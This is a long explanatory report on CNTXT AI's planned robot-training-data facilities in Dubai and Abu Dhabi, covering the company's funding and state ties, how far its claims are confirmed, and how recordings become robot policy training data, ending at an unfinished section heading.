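# CNTXT AI's planned robotics data facilities in the UAE

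## CNTXT AI and the business of robot training data

CNTXT AI is a data and AI company headquartered in Abu Dhabi. On 30 October 2026 its co-founder and chief executive, Mohammad Abu Sheikh, told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that the company would open several facilities in the United Arab Emirates, at least one of them in November, to collect robot training data and train robots. *Robotics data and training facilities to open in UAE* (Combs, 2026) reported the interview, and EconoTimes' *The National Reports CNTXT AI Plans UAE Robotics Data Expansion* (2026) followed with a summary the same evening. Most of what is known about the plan comes from CNTXT, which benefits if the plan looks large and well advanced.

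### Why robot data has to be made

Language models learned from text that people had put online for other reasons. Image recognition had ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and video generators had YouTube. Robotics has no comparable source, according to *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, an article by Davison for IBM. Many people have filmed themselves folding laundry, but their videos don't record the angle of a robot's elbow or the force in its fingers as it lifts the cloth. Ben Levin, who runs the physical AI business of the data company Scale AI, told Davison that data with these measurements has to come from "purpose-built facilities and infrastructure". CNTXT plans to open facilities of this kind.

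*Physical AI* is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. For example, a robot with two arms and a camera might fold towels. Many times a second, a trained model called the *policy* takes in the camera image and the position of the arms, together written *o*, and outputs the next movement, *a*. The policy is therefore a function π, with *a* = π(*o*). After each movement, the camera takes another picture and the loop repeats. At ten rounds a second, a thirty-second fold takes three hundred decisions. An early mistake, such as pinching two layers of cloth instead of one, changes the inputs the policy receives for the rest of the fold.

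A towel can crumple in more ways than an engineer could write rules for, so engineers train the policy on examples. A *demonstration* is one recorded performance of the task, by a person or by a robot under a person's control. In the simplest method, training adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded *o* is close to the *a* recorded with it. The policy then has little guidance in situations very different from the recorded ones, so buyers want demonstrations with small towels, wet towels and towels on dark tables. They want the recordings to include the movements as well as the pictures.

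*Teleoperation* supplies both. A person steers the robot's arms through the whole fold while a computer logs the sensor readings and the movements. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. Hao-Shu Fang, now a professor at the University of Maryland, began building a dataset of this kind in 2021. It holds more than 110,000 robot sequences across about 150 tasks. It includes readings of force, sound and touch because, Fang told Davison, a camera alone misses much of what happens on contact. From above, for example, a firm grip on a towel's hem can look the same as a failed one.

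A cheaper source of training data is *egocentric video*, which comes from a camera on the head or body and shows the wearer's hands at work. Anyone with a camera can record it while doing household tasks, without a robot. But human hands have five fingers, while the robot may have a two-pronged gripper, and the video contains no motor commands, so someone has to work out what the robot's action *a* would have been.

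Researchers disagree about how much robots can learn from data recorded from people. Fang wants to move away from teleoperation and towards sensors that people wear while doing everyday jobs, since people handle objects all day and nobody records it. Karl Pertsch, a researcher at Berkeley and Stanford, finds human video valuable but told Davison that "human data alone is not a silver bullet". Pertsch thinks fine control still requires a lot of data from robots. The disagreement is directly relevant to CNTXT because, according to EconoTimes, its robotics datasets use footage of people doing routine work, with the actions and objects labelled.

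*Simulation* needs neither an operator nor a camera wearer. A virtual robot can fold a virtual towel thousands of times overnight. Cloth is hard to simulate, though, and a policy that has mastered the virtual towel may fail with a real one. CNTXT argues that robots need varied examples tied to real tasks, which simulation alone does not provide. The argument is reasonable, but CNTXT has a commercial interest in making it because it sells the alternative to simulated data.

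Whether outsiders can sell robot data depends on whether data from one robot's body helps train robots with different bodies. A robot's *embodiment* is the body that a policy controls, with its arms, hands, joints and sensors. If towel data from one embodiment helped only that embodiment, each robot maker would have to collect its own, and an independent supplier would have little to offer beyond labour. In Open X-Embodiment, the best-known attempt to solve this problem, 21 institutions pooled data from 22 robot platforms. Pertsch, one of the organisers, described to Davison a robot that could pick up a Coke can after joint training on data from other robots that had encountered one, although its own data included none. This is a single anecdote from someone involved in the project, but it illustrates the transfer between robots that a seller of robot data depends on.

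The pooled data went into a newer kind of policy, the *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The same model might fold a towel or hang it up, depending on the instruction. According to Pertsch, most of these models use at least some of the Open X-Embodiment data. Training one requires recordings paired with descriptions in words, and CNTXT's original business was adding words to raw data.

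Robot training datasets are still small compared with those in other fields. Around 2023, the largest in research held a few tens of hours, Pertsch said, and Open X-Embodiment raised that to about 2,000. By comparison, CNTXT's own Arabic speech model was trained on more than 110,000 hours of speech. Companies have since collected more robot data, and Scale AI told Davison that it had gathered over 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data within a year.

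Abu Sheikh says the main challenge in robotics is now the supply of data and no longer hardware alone, according to *«سنتكست إيه آي» تستثمر 183 مليون درهم لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي المادي* (2026), a 19 November report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Levin takes a similar view, but both of them sell data. Fang and Pertsch carry more weight here because they are academics who gave much of their data away, though people who have spent years building datasets are also likely to think datasets matter. Even a robot trained on plenty of data will drop towels if its gripper is poor. Amulya Vishwanath, whose firm Techable VC invests in young physical AI companies, has a longer list of what is missing, which according to EconoTimes includes actuators (the motors that drive the joints), robotic hands, software and safety standards.

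### A labelling company

The *Why CNTXT* page on CNTXT AI's current website names the brothers Mohammad and Hassan Abu Sheikh as the company's founders. The company started in data labelling, in which people tag text, audio or images so that a model can learn from them. Sources differ on the founding year. The National and CairoScene's *UAE-Based CNTXT AI Tops Dh1.1 Billion in Committed Revenue* (2026) give 2024, while Wamda's *CNTXT AI closes $60 million Series A* (2026) gives 2023. The timeline on an older company page, *About us*, shows labelling work from October 2022.

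The rest of that timeline lists Arabic language projects. In January 2023 CNTXT was a "data studio" making content for private institutes. In April it began collecting and labelling data for a conversational Arabic model with its partner Astra, and in July it signed a joint venture with Tarjama, an Arabic annotation firm. By October 2023 it was helping G42, a large Abu Dhabi AI group, with a foundation model listed as "jase m42". The first word is probably a misspelling of Jais, the Arabic-English model that a G42 unit and its partners had released that August. In 2024 CNTXT started using language models to automate part of the labelling. The timeline ends in April 2024 and doesn't mention robots.

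The company's best-known product is Munsit, a model for Arabic speech. Arabic is hard for speech software because its spoken dialects differ so much from one another and from the written standard. CNTXT told CairoScene that Munsit's training speech covered over 25 dialects and that the model had drawn more than 300,000 users by October 2026. In June the company had reported 150,000 users and over a million minutes of processed speech, or about seven minutes per user, so many of them had presumably only tried it. CNTXT has used the figure 250 for three different counts. In the June press release it was the number of enterprises that Munsit serves, in October the number of CNTXT's government and enterprise customers, and on the website the number of organisations served to date.

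In June 2026 CNTXT bought Actualize, a start-up that makes Arabic voice agents, which is software that holds a spoken conversation and carries out tasks such as making a booking. Muhammed Shabreen and Khalid Ghiboub founded Actualize in 2023, according to Wamda's *UAE's CNTXT AI acquires Actualize to expand enterprise-grade Arabic AI agents* (2026). Their background, like CNTXT's, is in Arabic voice technology, and both now hold senior technical posts at CNTXT, Shabreen as chief technology officer and Ghiboub as vice-president of AI models.

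### The Series A and the Abu Dhabi government

On 16 June 2026 CNTXT announced a $60 million Series A, usually a young company's first large sale of shares to professional investors. BlueFive Capital, an asset manager with origins in the Gulf, and AI71, an Abu Dhabi AI company, led the investment together. The press release, which Wamda printed in full, does not give the amount each invested. It also reports that AI71 had earlier bought LocAI, Mohammad Abu Sheikh's previous venture, but gives no price or date.

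AI71's parent body is the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government entity whose applied research arm, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), developed the Falcon family of large language models. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company* reported that the council's commercial arm, VentureOne, formed AI71 to sell products based on Falcon. *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company* (Cabral, 2023) says the crown prince of Abu Dhabi launched the company in November 2023. AI71 has stayed close to the council since. *Inside VentureOne* (Ahmed, 2026) lists it as one of VentureOne's four ventures and quotes VentureOne's chief executive, Reda Nidhakou, on the "early-stage government-backed funding" that the ventures receive. Nidhakou also sits on AI71's board and spoke for the company in CNTXT's press release.

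It is less clear how much of AI71 the government still owns. None of these accounts lists its shareholders, and private investors may hold some of the shares, since ATRC says part of its work is attracting venture capital to its start-ups. AI71 can safely be described as a company that the state created and helped to fund, with a state official on its board.

AI71 already knew CNTXT when it invested. CNTXT was one of the partners at AI71's launch in 2023, and Telecom Review's *Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council Launches New AI Company AI71* lists its role as data labelling and annotation. CNTXT's timeline records an "exclusive deal" with AI71 in April 2024. By the summer of 2026, AI71 had used CNTXT's services, bought its founder's earlier company and taken a share in CNTXT itself. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence of CNTXT's merit than an outsider's would be, though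 AI71 must also have known CNTXT's work better than an outsider could. These accounts mention no earlier dealings between BlueFive and CNTXT.

The state connection may matter for robots too. CNTXT names TII as a research partner, and TII has a joint AI and robotics laboratory with the chip maker Nvidia. The laboratory's researchers work on humanoids, four-legged robots and robotic arms, according to TII's *Nvidia and Abu Dhabi institute launch joint AI and robotics lab*. The laboratory could use robot data, but neither TII nor CNTXT has said that it buys any from CNTXT.

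### The move into robot data

CNTXT AI was late to mention robots in its public statements. The June funding release does not mention them. It earmarks the money for product development, new markets and secure AI infrastructure, and its main theme is "sovereign" AI, which leaves customers in control of their own data. SceneNow's *UAE's CNTXT AI Raises $60 Million to Expand Sovereign AI Globally* (2026), published the same day, mentioned robotics only as one of the uses for CNTXT's labelling.

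By October, physical AI training was one of the company's three lines of business, alongside AI models and data for training and testing them. CNTXT said in a release that month that it already had robotics training facilities and a data collection network covering more than 300 use cases. In the same release, it announced its first American office and over $300 million in committed revenue (sales that customers have promised). The interview with The National came eleven days later.

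Part of the new business resembles the old one. Contributors use CNTXT's app, KLKT, to record everyday tasks in fields such as manufacturing and hospitality. Software and then human reviewers check the recordings, much as a labelling firm checks its tags. The company says it has more than 100,000 contributors in over 20 countries. It has also built KPTUR, a device worn on the head and wrist that records how people move and handle objects.

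Al Bayan describes teleoperation and motion capture as technologies that CNTXT is still developing. Most of the data the company can supply in volume today is therefore recordings of people, which Pertsch considers insufficient on their own. Recording robots requires robots, operators and space for both.

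## What the public record says about the facilities

Between 19 October and 19 November 2026, CNTXT described its robot facilities in press releases, an interview and job adverts. CairoScene, EconoTimes and Al Bayan based their reports on these statements, and none mentions visiting a site. EconoTimes published a picture of a robot arm in a Dubai data facility, labelled as AI-generated.

### From labelling to a building plan

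In June CNTXT described robotics as one use for its labelling, according to MEA Tech Watch's *CNTXT AI Closes $60M Series A to Deploy Sovereign AI Globally* (2026). A labelling firm can work on recordings from its customers without owning robots or a facility to house them. But in an undated job advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Robotics data engineer*, CNTXT sought a senior engineer to build systems for collecting robot data as well as processing and labelling it. CNTXT preferred candidates who had worked with humanoid robots. The data would include camera images, lidar (distances measured with laser light) and readings from inertial sensors, which track movement and tilt.

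On 19 October CNTXT said that it had "dedicated robotics training facilities", but EconoTimes found no UAE locations or opening dates in the release. The facilities were a minor part of the announcement, which was mainly about sales and expansion in the United States. Two Arabic news sites, Khaberni (*CNTXT AI تتخطى حاجز الـ300 مليون دولار في معدل الإيرادات التعاقدية*, 2026) and Saraya News (*رائد الأعمال الأردني محمد أبو شيخ يقود CNTXT AI*), put the $300 million in contracted revenue and the American expansion in their headlines. CairoScene reported that CNTXT would hire a commercial team of 15 to 25 people in the United States within a year, but gave no staff numbers for the robotics facilities.

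The National published Combs's interview with Abu Sheikh on 30 October. Combs also had a CNTXT release that gave more specific figures of 30,000 square feet of robotics data facilities in Dubai and Abu Dhabi and up to $50 million in spending. EconoTimes repeated these figures that evening. Both figures come from CNTXT, so their appearance in two outlets doesn't make them better supported. EconoTimes also compared the interview with CNTXT's careers page, where it found a Dubai collection site and a second site in preparation.

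Al Bayan's report of 19 November has the fullest description of the buildings. It says CNTXT is setting up specialised facilities in Dubai and Abu Dhabi with imitation homes and workplaces, areas for collecting data, and areas for testing robots and preparing them for real operating conditions. It gives no floor area and no opening date.

### What the floor area and the budget mean

EconoTimes gives a total of 30,000 square feet across the two cities, which is about 2,800 square metres, or roughly two-fifths of a football pitch. It doesn't say how the space is divided, so one city may have most of it. Some of the space will be used for purposes other than recording, since Al Bayan mentions technical facilities alongside the imitation rooms.

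Floor area is a poor guide to how much data a site can produce. The monthly output is roughly

*H* = *s* × *h* × *d* × *a*

where *s* is the number of recording stations, *h* the hours each one records per day, *d* the working days in the month, and *a* the share of recordings that pass quality checks. Suppose a site has 40 stations that each record six hours a day for 22 days, and 70% of the recordings pass. It would produce about 3,700 accepted hours a month. With 15 stations, three hours a day and half the recordings passing, it would produce about 500. These inputs are invented, but both arrangements would fit in 2,800 square metres, and CNTXT has published none of the real values. Scale AI's figure of over 100,000 hours within a year, for comparison, works out at more than 8,000 a month.

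According to EconoTimes, the $50 million covers robotics hardware, distribution and facilities across the United States and the Middle East, rather than the UAE sites alone. "Distribution" probably means placing robots with the businesses that will use them. Abu Sheikh told Al Bayan that the next stage was to speed up large-scale robot deployment, and CNTXT's strategy is to connect robot developers with companies that could use their robots. Money spent on placing robots may eventually bring in data, but it doesn't build or equip a collection site.

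EconoTimes gave the investment as "up to $50 million", which could mean far less. Three weeks later Al Bayan reported $50 million, or 183 million dirhams, without the qualification. CNTXT may have made a firmer commitment in between, or an editor may have left out "up to". Neither outlet says where the money comes from or how many years the spending covers. The sum equals five-sixths of the June funding round, so using that round to pay for the expansion would leave little for the other purposes CNTXT named at the time.

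### Imitation rooms and real workplaces

CNTXT's plan for imitation homes and workplaces is slightly awkward for its sales pitch, because an imitation kitchen is closer to a lab than to a real workplace. According to EconoTimes, the company argues that footage from active workplaces can expose models to changing conditions that controlled demonstrations may miss. It also tells applicants on its *Careers* page, "We start from real workplaces, not lab demos."

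Imitation rooms and real workplaces can complement each other. CNTXT told Al Bayan that it has a network of 500 partner companies, including factories and hotels, where it can collect data and test robots. Recording people in these places takes little more than a camera. Running an unfinished robot there is harder, because it may drop plates or get in the way of guests. In an imitation kitchen, staff can put the plates back, move the lamp and run the task again. By CNTXT's own argument, the new rooms are probably more useful for working with robots than for recording people.

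Al Bayan doesn't name any of the 500 partners, or say how many have allowed recording or how many have agreed to have a robot on the premises.

The table sets out the main claims and how far anyone outside the company has confirmed them.

| Claim | Where it appeared | Date in 2026 | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNTXT already has robotics training facilities | CNTXT release, reported by CairoScene and EconoTimes | 19 October | None; no locations given |
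| It has a collection site in Dubai and is preparing a second site | CNTXT careers page, reported by EconoTimes | 30 October | None |
| The Dubai and Abu Dhabi facilities cover 30,000 square feet | CNTXT release, reported by The National and then EconoTimes | 30 October | None for the area; Al Bayan repeats the two cities from CNTXT |
| It will spend up to $50 million in the US and Middle East | The National, summarised by EconoTimes | 30 October | Al Bayan repeats the sum from CNTXT, without "up to" |
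| At least one UAE facility will start operating in November | Abu Sheikh's interview with Combs | 30 October | No report of an opening found |
| The sites will have imitation homes and workplaces and robot testing areas | Al Bayan | 19 November | None |

### How much of this is new

CNTXT said that it had robot facilities, then announced eleven days later that it would open some. The most likely explanation is that it was already collecting data in Dubai and is now adding space and equipment. EconoTimes reported that the second site was meant to roughly double the hours of data delivered each month, which implies that CNTXT was already delivering data. The National's photo caption likewise described CNTXT as "expanding" its physical AI training business. A company also has little reason to invent a workplace in its recruitment material, because the people it hires will expect to work there.

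If this is right, the 30,000 square feet may include space that CNTXT was already using, and the addition could be much smaller than that. The existing site may also differ in kind from the planned ones. A "collection facility" need not contain any robots, because people wearing cameras can record themselves in an ordinary room, so the robots may be a bigger change than the extra floor space.

Alternatively, some of the facilities may be abroad, since CNTXT gave no locations for them in its October release and has contributors in more than 20 countries. It may also have counted rooms on its partners' premises, or described sites still under construction as though they were running. Al Bayan's report fits this last explanation best, because it presents the facilities in both cities as still being set up and doesn't mention an existing site in Dubai.

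On 22 November, the main listing on CNTXT's careers page mentioned neither the Dubai site nor the second one. EconoTimes may have read an individual job advert, or CNTXT may have changed the page in the intervening three weeks. EconoTimes noted that CNTXT did not identify the second site as part of the expansion that The National had reported. The second site could be the Abu Dhabi facility, another building in Dubai or a site outside the UAE.

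### Whether the first site has opened

A search of English-language news from 1 November onwards found no report that a facility had opened. It could have missed an opening that only Arabic outlets or CNTXT's social media covered. CNTXT could also have started work without announcing it.

Al Bayan's report is the best evidence of a delay, but it is weak. It appeared with eleven days of November left, enough time for a nearly finished site to open. It also contains the same $50 million figure and two cities as the October material, so parts of it may reuse text CNTXT wrote weeks earlier. In that case, "being set up" would describe the sites as they were in October.

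CNTXT's recruitment is weak evidence for the same conclusion. On 22 November it was still advertising for a lead robotics engineer in Abu Dhabi to be responsible for "the robots, the rigs, the sensors, the operators". A site could hardly run at full capacity with nobody in charge of these things. But companies often leave adverts up after filling a post, and CNTXT may already have someone doing the job under another title. On the same page, CNTXT describes its lead security engineer post as its first dedicated security hire, but its summary of the robotics post doesn't describe that as a first hire.

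The lack of publicity is perhaps more telling. CNTXT had announced an acquisition, a funding round, a sales milestone and an American office in the preceding six months. It would have had good reason to announce this opening too, since its chief executive had promised it in a national newspaper. A delay, or a quiet start with part of the equipment, therefore looks more likely than a full opening in November.

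### What CNTXT has not disclosed

None of these reports gives an address for any of the sites. An address would let a reporter visit and would show whether the Dubai facility on the careers page is one of those announced. The reports also don't give the number of robots or their makes. A customer building humanoids with five-fingered hands would want to know whether CNTXT had bought robots of that kind or fixed arms with grippers.

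CNTXT also hasn't said how many operators it has or plans to hire. They would work at the sites every day, managed by the lead robotics engineer. The company's job listings don't show how many people will staff the sites. It had 57 open roles on 22 November, but these included biology experts, programmers and a product designer. It advertised the robotics data collector role in "multiple countries", with pay per accepted hour, so those recruits may never enter a UAE facility.

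CairoScene reported that American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud computing networks), AI developers and large enterprises were driving demand. Khaberni also reported that American technology companies were leading demand, but it was describing combined demand for data products, Arabic models and robot training. Neither outlet names a buyer of robot data, and CairoScene doesn't say how much of the $300 million in committed revenue comes from robotics. Suppliers often have to keep their customers' names confidential, but CNTXT could publish robotics' share of its sales without naming anyone.

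The closest thing to an output figure is the aim of roughly doubling monthly delivered hours, but it is given without a current total, so the target number of hours is unknown. EconoTimes' account also doesn't specify whether the hours are from the Dubai site alone or the whole company, including those that contributors record on their own with the app. If they cover the whole company, the second site would have to produce about as much as the Dubai site and the contributors in more than 20 countries combined.

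## How recorded work becomes training data

CNTXT's new sites could record tasks such as clearing a breakfast table in a mock hotel room. A person puts the cup, plate and glass on a tray and the crumpled napkin in a bin. This can be done in a minute or two, but turning the recording into data a robot can learn from takes much longer.

CNTXT has published few details of how it does this, but other data companies and laboratories have described the individual steps.

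### Planning the task

Someone first has to write down what counts as clearing the table. The recording might start with the person's hands at their sides and end when the table is empty. If the data is for a robot with two-pronged grippers, the instructions should tell people to carry one thing at a time, because the robot can't hook a cup and a glass on different fingers.

The plan also covers what changes between recordings. Five cups, four plates, three lamp settings and six layouts give 360 versions of the table. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest openly released collection of teleoperated recordings, in which the objects and starting positions vary within each task. Its 134,806 recordings average 95 seconds. At that length, recording each version of the table once would take nine and a half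 hours.

Poor planning can waste recordings. Digital Divide Data, which sells data services, gives the example of a mid-project firmware update that changes how a device records timestamps and makes whole sessions unusable.

### Four ways to record it

CNTXT's cheapest method is its phone app, KLKT. According to CNTXT AI's *Get paid for everyday tasks, from your phone*, contributors wear their own phone on a head strap, and an iPhone 11, Pixel 6 or Galaxy S21 is good enough. The phone films the table from roughly where the wearer's eyes are. Software has to estimate finger positions from the images, and the estimates get worse when an object such as a cup hides the fingertips. An iPhone 11 has no lidar, so software must estimate distances too. CaryX, which sells similar recordings, uses iPhone Pro models with lidar and supplies depth in metres, the joint positions of both hands, and a label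 for each moment when a hand touches an object.

KPTUR, the company's wearable device, adds a unit on the wrist. CNTXT hasn't published its price or its sensors. A wrist camera could film the fingers when the back of the hand blocks the view from the head, and a motion sensor could record turns of the wrist that are too quick for video. Neither would measure how hard the fingers squeeze. Getting devices to the people who wear them takes more organising than an app download, but it is possible on a large scale. Knox Labs' *Physical AI Data Services* describes a fleet of about 2,000 headsets that the company managed for one recording programme in American homes. KPTUR's competitors include a head-worn device from the Singapore firm Ropedia, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Ropedia launches next-gen wearable capture device for robotic AI training data* (2026).

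Motion capture, which CNTXT is still developing, follows the body with sensors in gloves or a suit, or with cameras around the room that track markers. Glove sensors can measure finger joint angles even when the cup hides the fingers. But the system tracks the cup only if it has a marker, and gloves can make people clumsier.

Data from teleoperation, the fourth method, includes the robot's own movements. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source software library for robot learning, includes code for a simple set-up in which the operator moves a small control arm. The program reads the control arm's position as an action and sends it to the robot, so the logged action is the command the robot received. Many robots also measure the torque, or turning force, in their joints, which can show changes that a camera misses. An article in The Robot Report gives the example of a coffee pot that looks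 the same as it empties, while the torque at the robot's wrist falls.

Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that teleoperation operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the data may be poor for delicate handling. Potter also believes that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training.

The paper *AoE* estimates that equipping one person costs under $20 for a phone mount, over $2,000 for wearables such as motion-capture gloves, and over $50,000 for teleoperation. The paper proposes a phone-based system, so its estimates may favor phones, and cheaper robots exist. Allshire and colleagues mention a two-armed robot at $30,000 and chose a less expensive model. Even so, a teleoperation station costs hundreds of times as much as a head strap.

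| Method | Records | Misses | Equipment cost per person | Needed to map the data to a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLKT (phone on a head strap) | Video from the wearer's viewpoint | Measured finger positions, force | Lowest, as contributors use their own phones | Estimating the hands from video, then converting their movements |
| KPTUR (head and wrist) | Movement and handling of objects; sensors unpublished | Probably grip force | Unpublished | Converting hand movements, probably from better estimates |
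| Motion capture | Body and hand positions, joint angles | Objects without markers, usually force | Thousands of dollars | Converting human joint angles to the robot's |
| Teleoperation | Camera images, robot joint angles, commands, often torque | Natural human dexterity and touch | Tens of thousands of dollars | Nothing for the same robot; conversion for a different one |

### From a human hand to a robot's

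Before a robot can learn from a recording of a person, software has to find the person's hands in it. *OpenEgo* (2025) merged six sets of first-person recordings, totaling 1,107 hours, into one format that stores each hand as the positions of 21 joints.

The software can place a two-pronged gripper between the person's thumb and index finger and set its opening to the distance between them. It then calculates the joint angles that would bring the arm there, and discards movements that the arm can't make or that would drive its elbow into the table.

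A robot hand with several fingers is harder. A common approach is to look for the joint angles *q* that minimise

Σₖ ‖*f*ₖ(*q*) − *p*ₖ‖²

where *p*ₖ is the position of the person's *k*-th fingertip and *f*ₖ(*q*) is where the robot's matching fingertip would be. The sum adds up the squared gaps between them. Robot fingers differ in length from human ones, so some gap usually remains, and a gap of a few millimetres can decide whether a glass slips. The calculation also involves only positions. It can put the fingers around the glass without giving any indication of how hard they should grip.

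Another option is to skip the conversion. *AoE*'s experiments used a training method that doesn't need a robot action for every video. The model learns from human recordings by predicting what later frames will contain, and learns actions from teleoperation. The largest dataset for folding a scarf combined 50 teleoperated demonstrations with 200 phone recordings, so the method reduced but didn't eliminate the need for robot data.

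A supplier of human video has to process it as well as collect it. A report in a South Korean technology newspaper, *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026), describes extracting actions from large amounts of first-person video as the key technology and says South Korean AI companies are now competing over it.

### From raw files to accepted hours

Each recording combines several streams of data captured at different rates. SyncRobotic's *An egocentric robot-data factory, in your pocket* describes a phone app that takes 15 pictures a second, along with 60 readings of the phone's position and 100 from its motion sensor. Software matches each picture with readings taken at nearly the same time. For depth readings, the app allows a gap of up to a tenth of a second. A hand reaching for a cup at half a metre a second moves five centimetres in that time, so a badly matched reading could place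 the fingers beside the handle instead of on it.

CNTXT's advert on IT Jobs Watch is for an engineer who can align these streams and calibrate the sensors. Calibration includes measuring where each camera is relative to the robot. If someone knocks a camera and nobody recalibrates it, the cup will appear to be in the wrong place in every later recording.

Automatic checks can catch some faults during recording. *フィジカルAIの実現へ FastLabelが「高品質なデータ」で変えるロボット開発の現場*, a Nikkei Business article paid for by the Japanese company FastLabel, describes how the company found that missing camera frames, network delays and faulty sensors often came to light only after a session. Its software now checks for these faults during recording and gives each saved file a pass or fail. The problem is plausible, since a wrist camera that fails unnoticed early in a shift can spoil the whole shift's work.

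Human reviewers can then judge things that software may miss, such as whether the napkin went into the bin or just behind it. Claru's *Egocentric Data Collection for Robotics* lists three checks for household recordings: the video matches the task, the camera is steady and the activity is complete. KLKT rejects recordings for similar reasons, including blurry or dark images, duplicates and failure to follow the instructions.

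Recordings that pass count toward *accepted hours*, which are the hours contributors are paid for. Accepted hours measure output better than raw hours because they exclude unusable footage. But each supplier sets its own standard for acceptance and can raise its total by lowering that standard. An hour of one person clearing the same table forty times might also pass every check and still teach a robot less than an hour recorded across forty hotel rooms. Claru advises buyers to confirm how a supplier defines accepted volume. CNTXT hasn't published a full definition of accepted hours or its acceptance rate for robot recordings.

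Annotators then add the labels. They might divide the 95 seconds into "pick up the cup", "put the cup on the tray" and so on, and outline the cup in the pictures. CNTXT's advert also mentions tracking the joints of people and robots, and recording how objects relate, such as a cup standing on a tray. The work is slow. Allshire and colleagues published labels for the steps within tasks covering 1,552 of their 3,553 hours. CNTXT has years of experience in labelling, so it probably knows this part of the process best.

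### What a finished record contains

CNTXT told Al Bayan that it prepares its data to standards including LeRobot and RLDS. Both organise recordings into *episodes*, each usually covering one attempt at a task.

LeRobot comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. According to its *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, the format keeps the numbers in tables and the pictures in MP4 videos. A third set of files holds the frame rate, the task descriptions and where each episode starts and ends. Many episodes share a file, because a computer handles a few large files faster than millions of small ones.

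In Google's RLDS format, an episode is a sequence of steps, each with an observation, an action, a reward and a discount (Ramos and Hussenot, *RLDS*, 2021). The reward and discount are for robots that learn from scores, and simple imitation doesn't need them. One dataset in this format, TensorFlow's *ucsd kitchen dataset converted externally to rlds*, has in each step a camera picture, 21 numbers for the angles, speeds and torques of the robot's joints, an action of eight numbers and a written instruction.

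The table below shows one time step from the table-clearing task, as a one-armed robot closes its gripper on the cup. The values are invented, but the field names follow Hugging Face's documentation and ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.trajectory.convert_to_lerobot*, a program that converts simulated recordings to the format.

| LeRobot field | Example | Meaning | In RLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
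| observation.images.top | Frame 372 of the video | View from above the table | Image in the observation |
| observation.state | 0.12, −0.85, 1.31, 0.04, 0.77, −0.20, 0.62 | Six joint angles in radians, then the gripper opening (1 is fully open) | State in the observation |
| action | 0.13, −0.84, 1.30, 0.04, 0.78, −0.20, 0.40 | Positions that the operator commanded next | Action |
| timestamp | 12.4 | Seconds since the episode began | Optional; RLDS keeps the steps in order |
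| frame_index | 372 | Position in the episode, at 30 frames a second | Place in the sequence |
| episode_index | 5083 | Number of the recording | The episode that contains the step |
| task_index | 7 | Refers to "Put the cup on the tray" | Written instruction |

A buyer can load data in either format without writing much new software. The action column might hold a robot's commands or an estimate of where someone's hand went, and CaryX delivers its recordings of people in LeRobot's format too. CNTXT's use of these standards therefore doesn't show that it has recorded any robots.

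### Training the policy

Training looks for the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most probable, given the observations recorded with them:

θ̂ = arg max Σᵢ Σₜ log π(*a*ᵢₜ | *o*ᵢₜ; θ)

Here θ stands for the numbers in the policy that training adjusts, and there may be billions of them. The letter *i* counts the demonstrations, and *t* counts the time steps within each one. At each step, *o*ᵢₜ is what the robot's sensors recorded and *a*ᵢₜ is the action the operator took. π(*a*ᵢₜ | *o*ᵢₜ; θ) is the probability the policy assigns to that action given that observation. Taking logarithms turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute. "Arg max" means the value of θ that makes the sum largest, written θ̂.

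The policy has to give probabilities because people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose the glass stands in front of the cup, and half the operators reach round it to the left and half to the right. A policy that learned the average movement would hit the glass. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) identifies diffusion and flow matching as the most popular methods today. Both train a model to turn random noise into a plausible action, so the robot can go left or right without averaging the two.

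The formula has no term for whether an action was good or bad, so if an operator fumbles the cup and the recording passes review, training makes the fumble more likely too.

In Allshire and colleagues' system, the policy receives pictures from one camera above the table and one on each gripper, plus 14 numbers describing the two arms' joints. It outputs the next 30 target positions for the joints, enough for one second of movement.

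### Why small errors grow

A small mistake can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers. If it grips a cup slightly too high, the cup tilts, and the robot's next movement is likely to be worse.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and takes two minutes to clear the table, for a total of 1,200 decisions. If each decision has a one in a thousand chance of an error the policy can't recover from, the chance of finishing without such an error is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%. For a task twice as long, it is about 9%.

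The damage also grows faster than the length of the task. If ε is the chance of an error at each decision and *T* is the number of decisions, an unrecoverable error at decision *t* spoils the remaining *T* − *t*. On average, about ε*T*²/2 decisions are spoiled, as long as ε*T* is small. If the policy can recover within *k* decisions, the average falls to about ε*Tk*. With 1,200 decisions and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the average is 72 spoiled decisions without recovery and 1.2 if recovery takes ten decisions.

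Real robots show a similar pattern. After training on 7,000 hours of robot data, one of Allshire and colleagues' models fully loaded a dish rack in 30% of trials, although its average progress through the task was about 76%. One would expect such a gap if a single mistake can spoil a mostly successful run, but the averages don't show when the mistakes happened.

Corrective demonstrations teach the policy to recover from mistakes. An operator lets the robot clear the table and takes over when the cup starts to tilt. Engineers then add the recording of the correction to the training data and retrain the policy. In the original version, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), an expert supplies the right action for situations that the policy's own actions led to. Allshire and colleagues say more complex skills need this kind of extra training. A person wearing a head camera can't easily provide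 the data for it, because people don't make the same mistakes as the robot.

Committing to several movements at once can also help. In Park and Levine's simulations, policies that chose one movement at a time failed almost completely on two tasks, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. Policies that chose 25 at a time did much better. Fewer decisions leave fewer chances for error, but this may not be the whole explanation. Park and Levine cite an experiment in which a policy that chose every movement separately, using slightly old observations, did just as well. They also hypothesize that a person's next movement depends on what they were already doing, such as moving a hand toward or away from a cup, which the current observation may not show.

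### What a mock room adds

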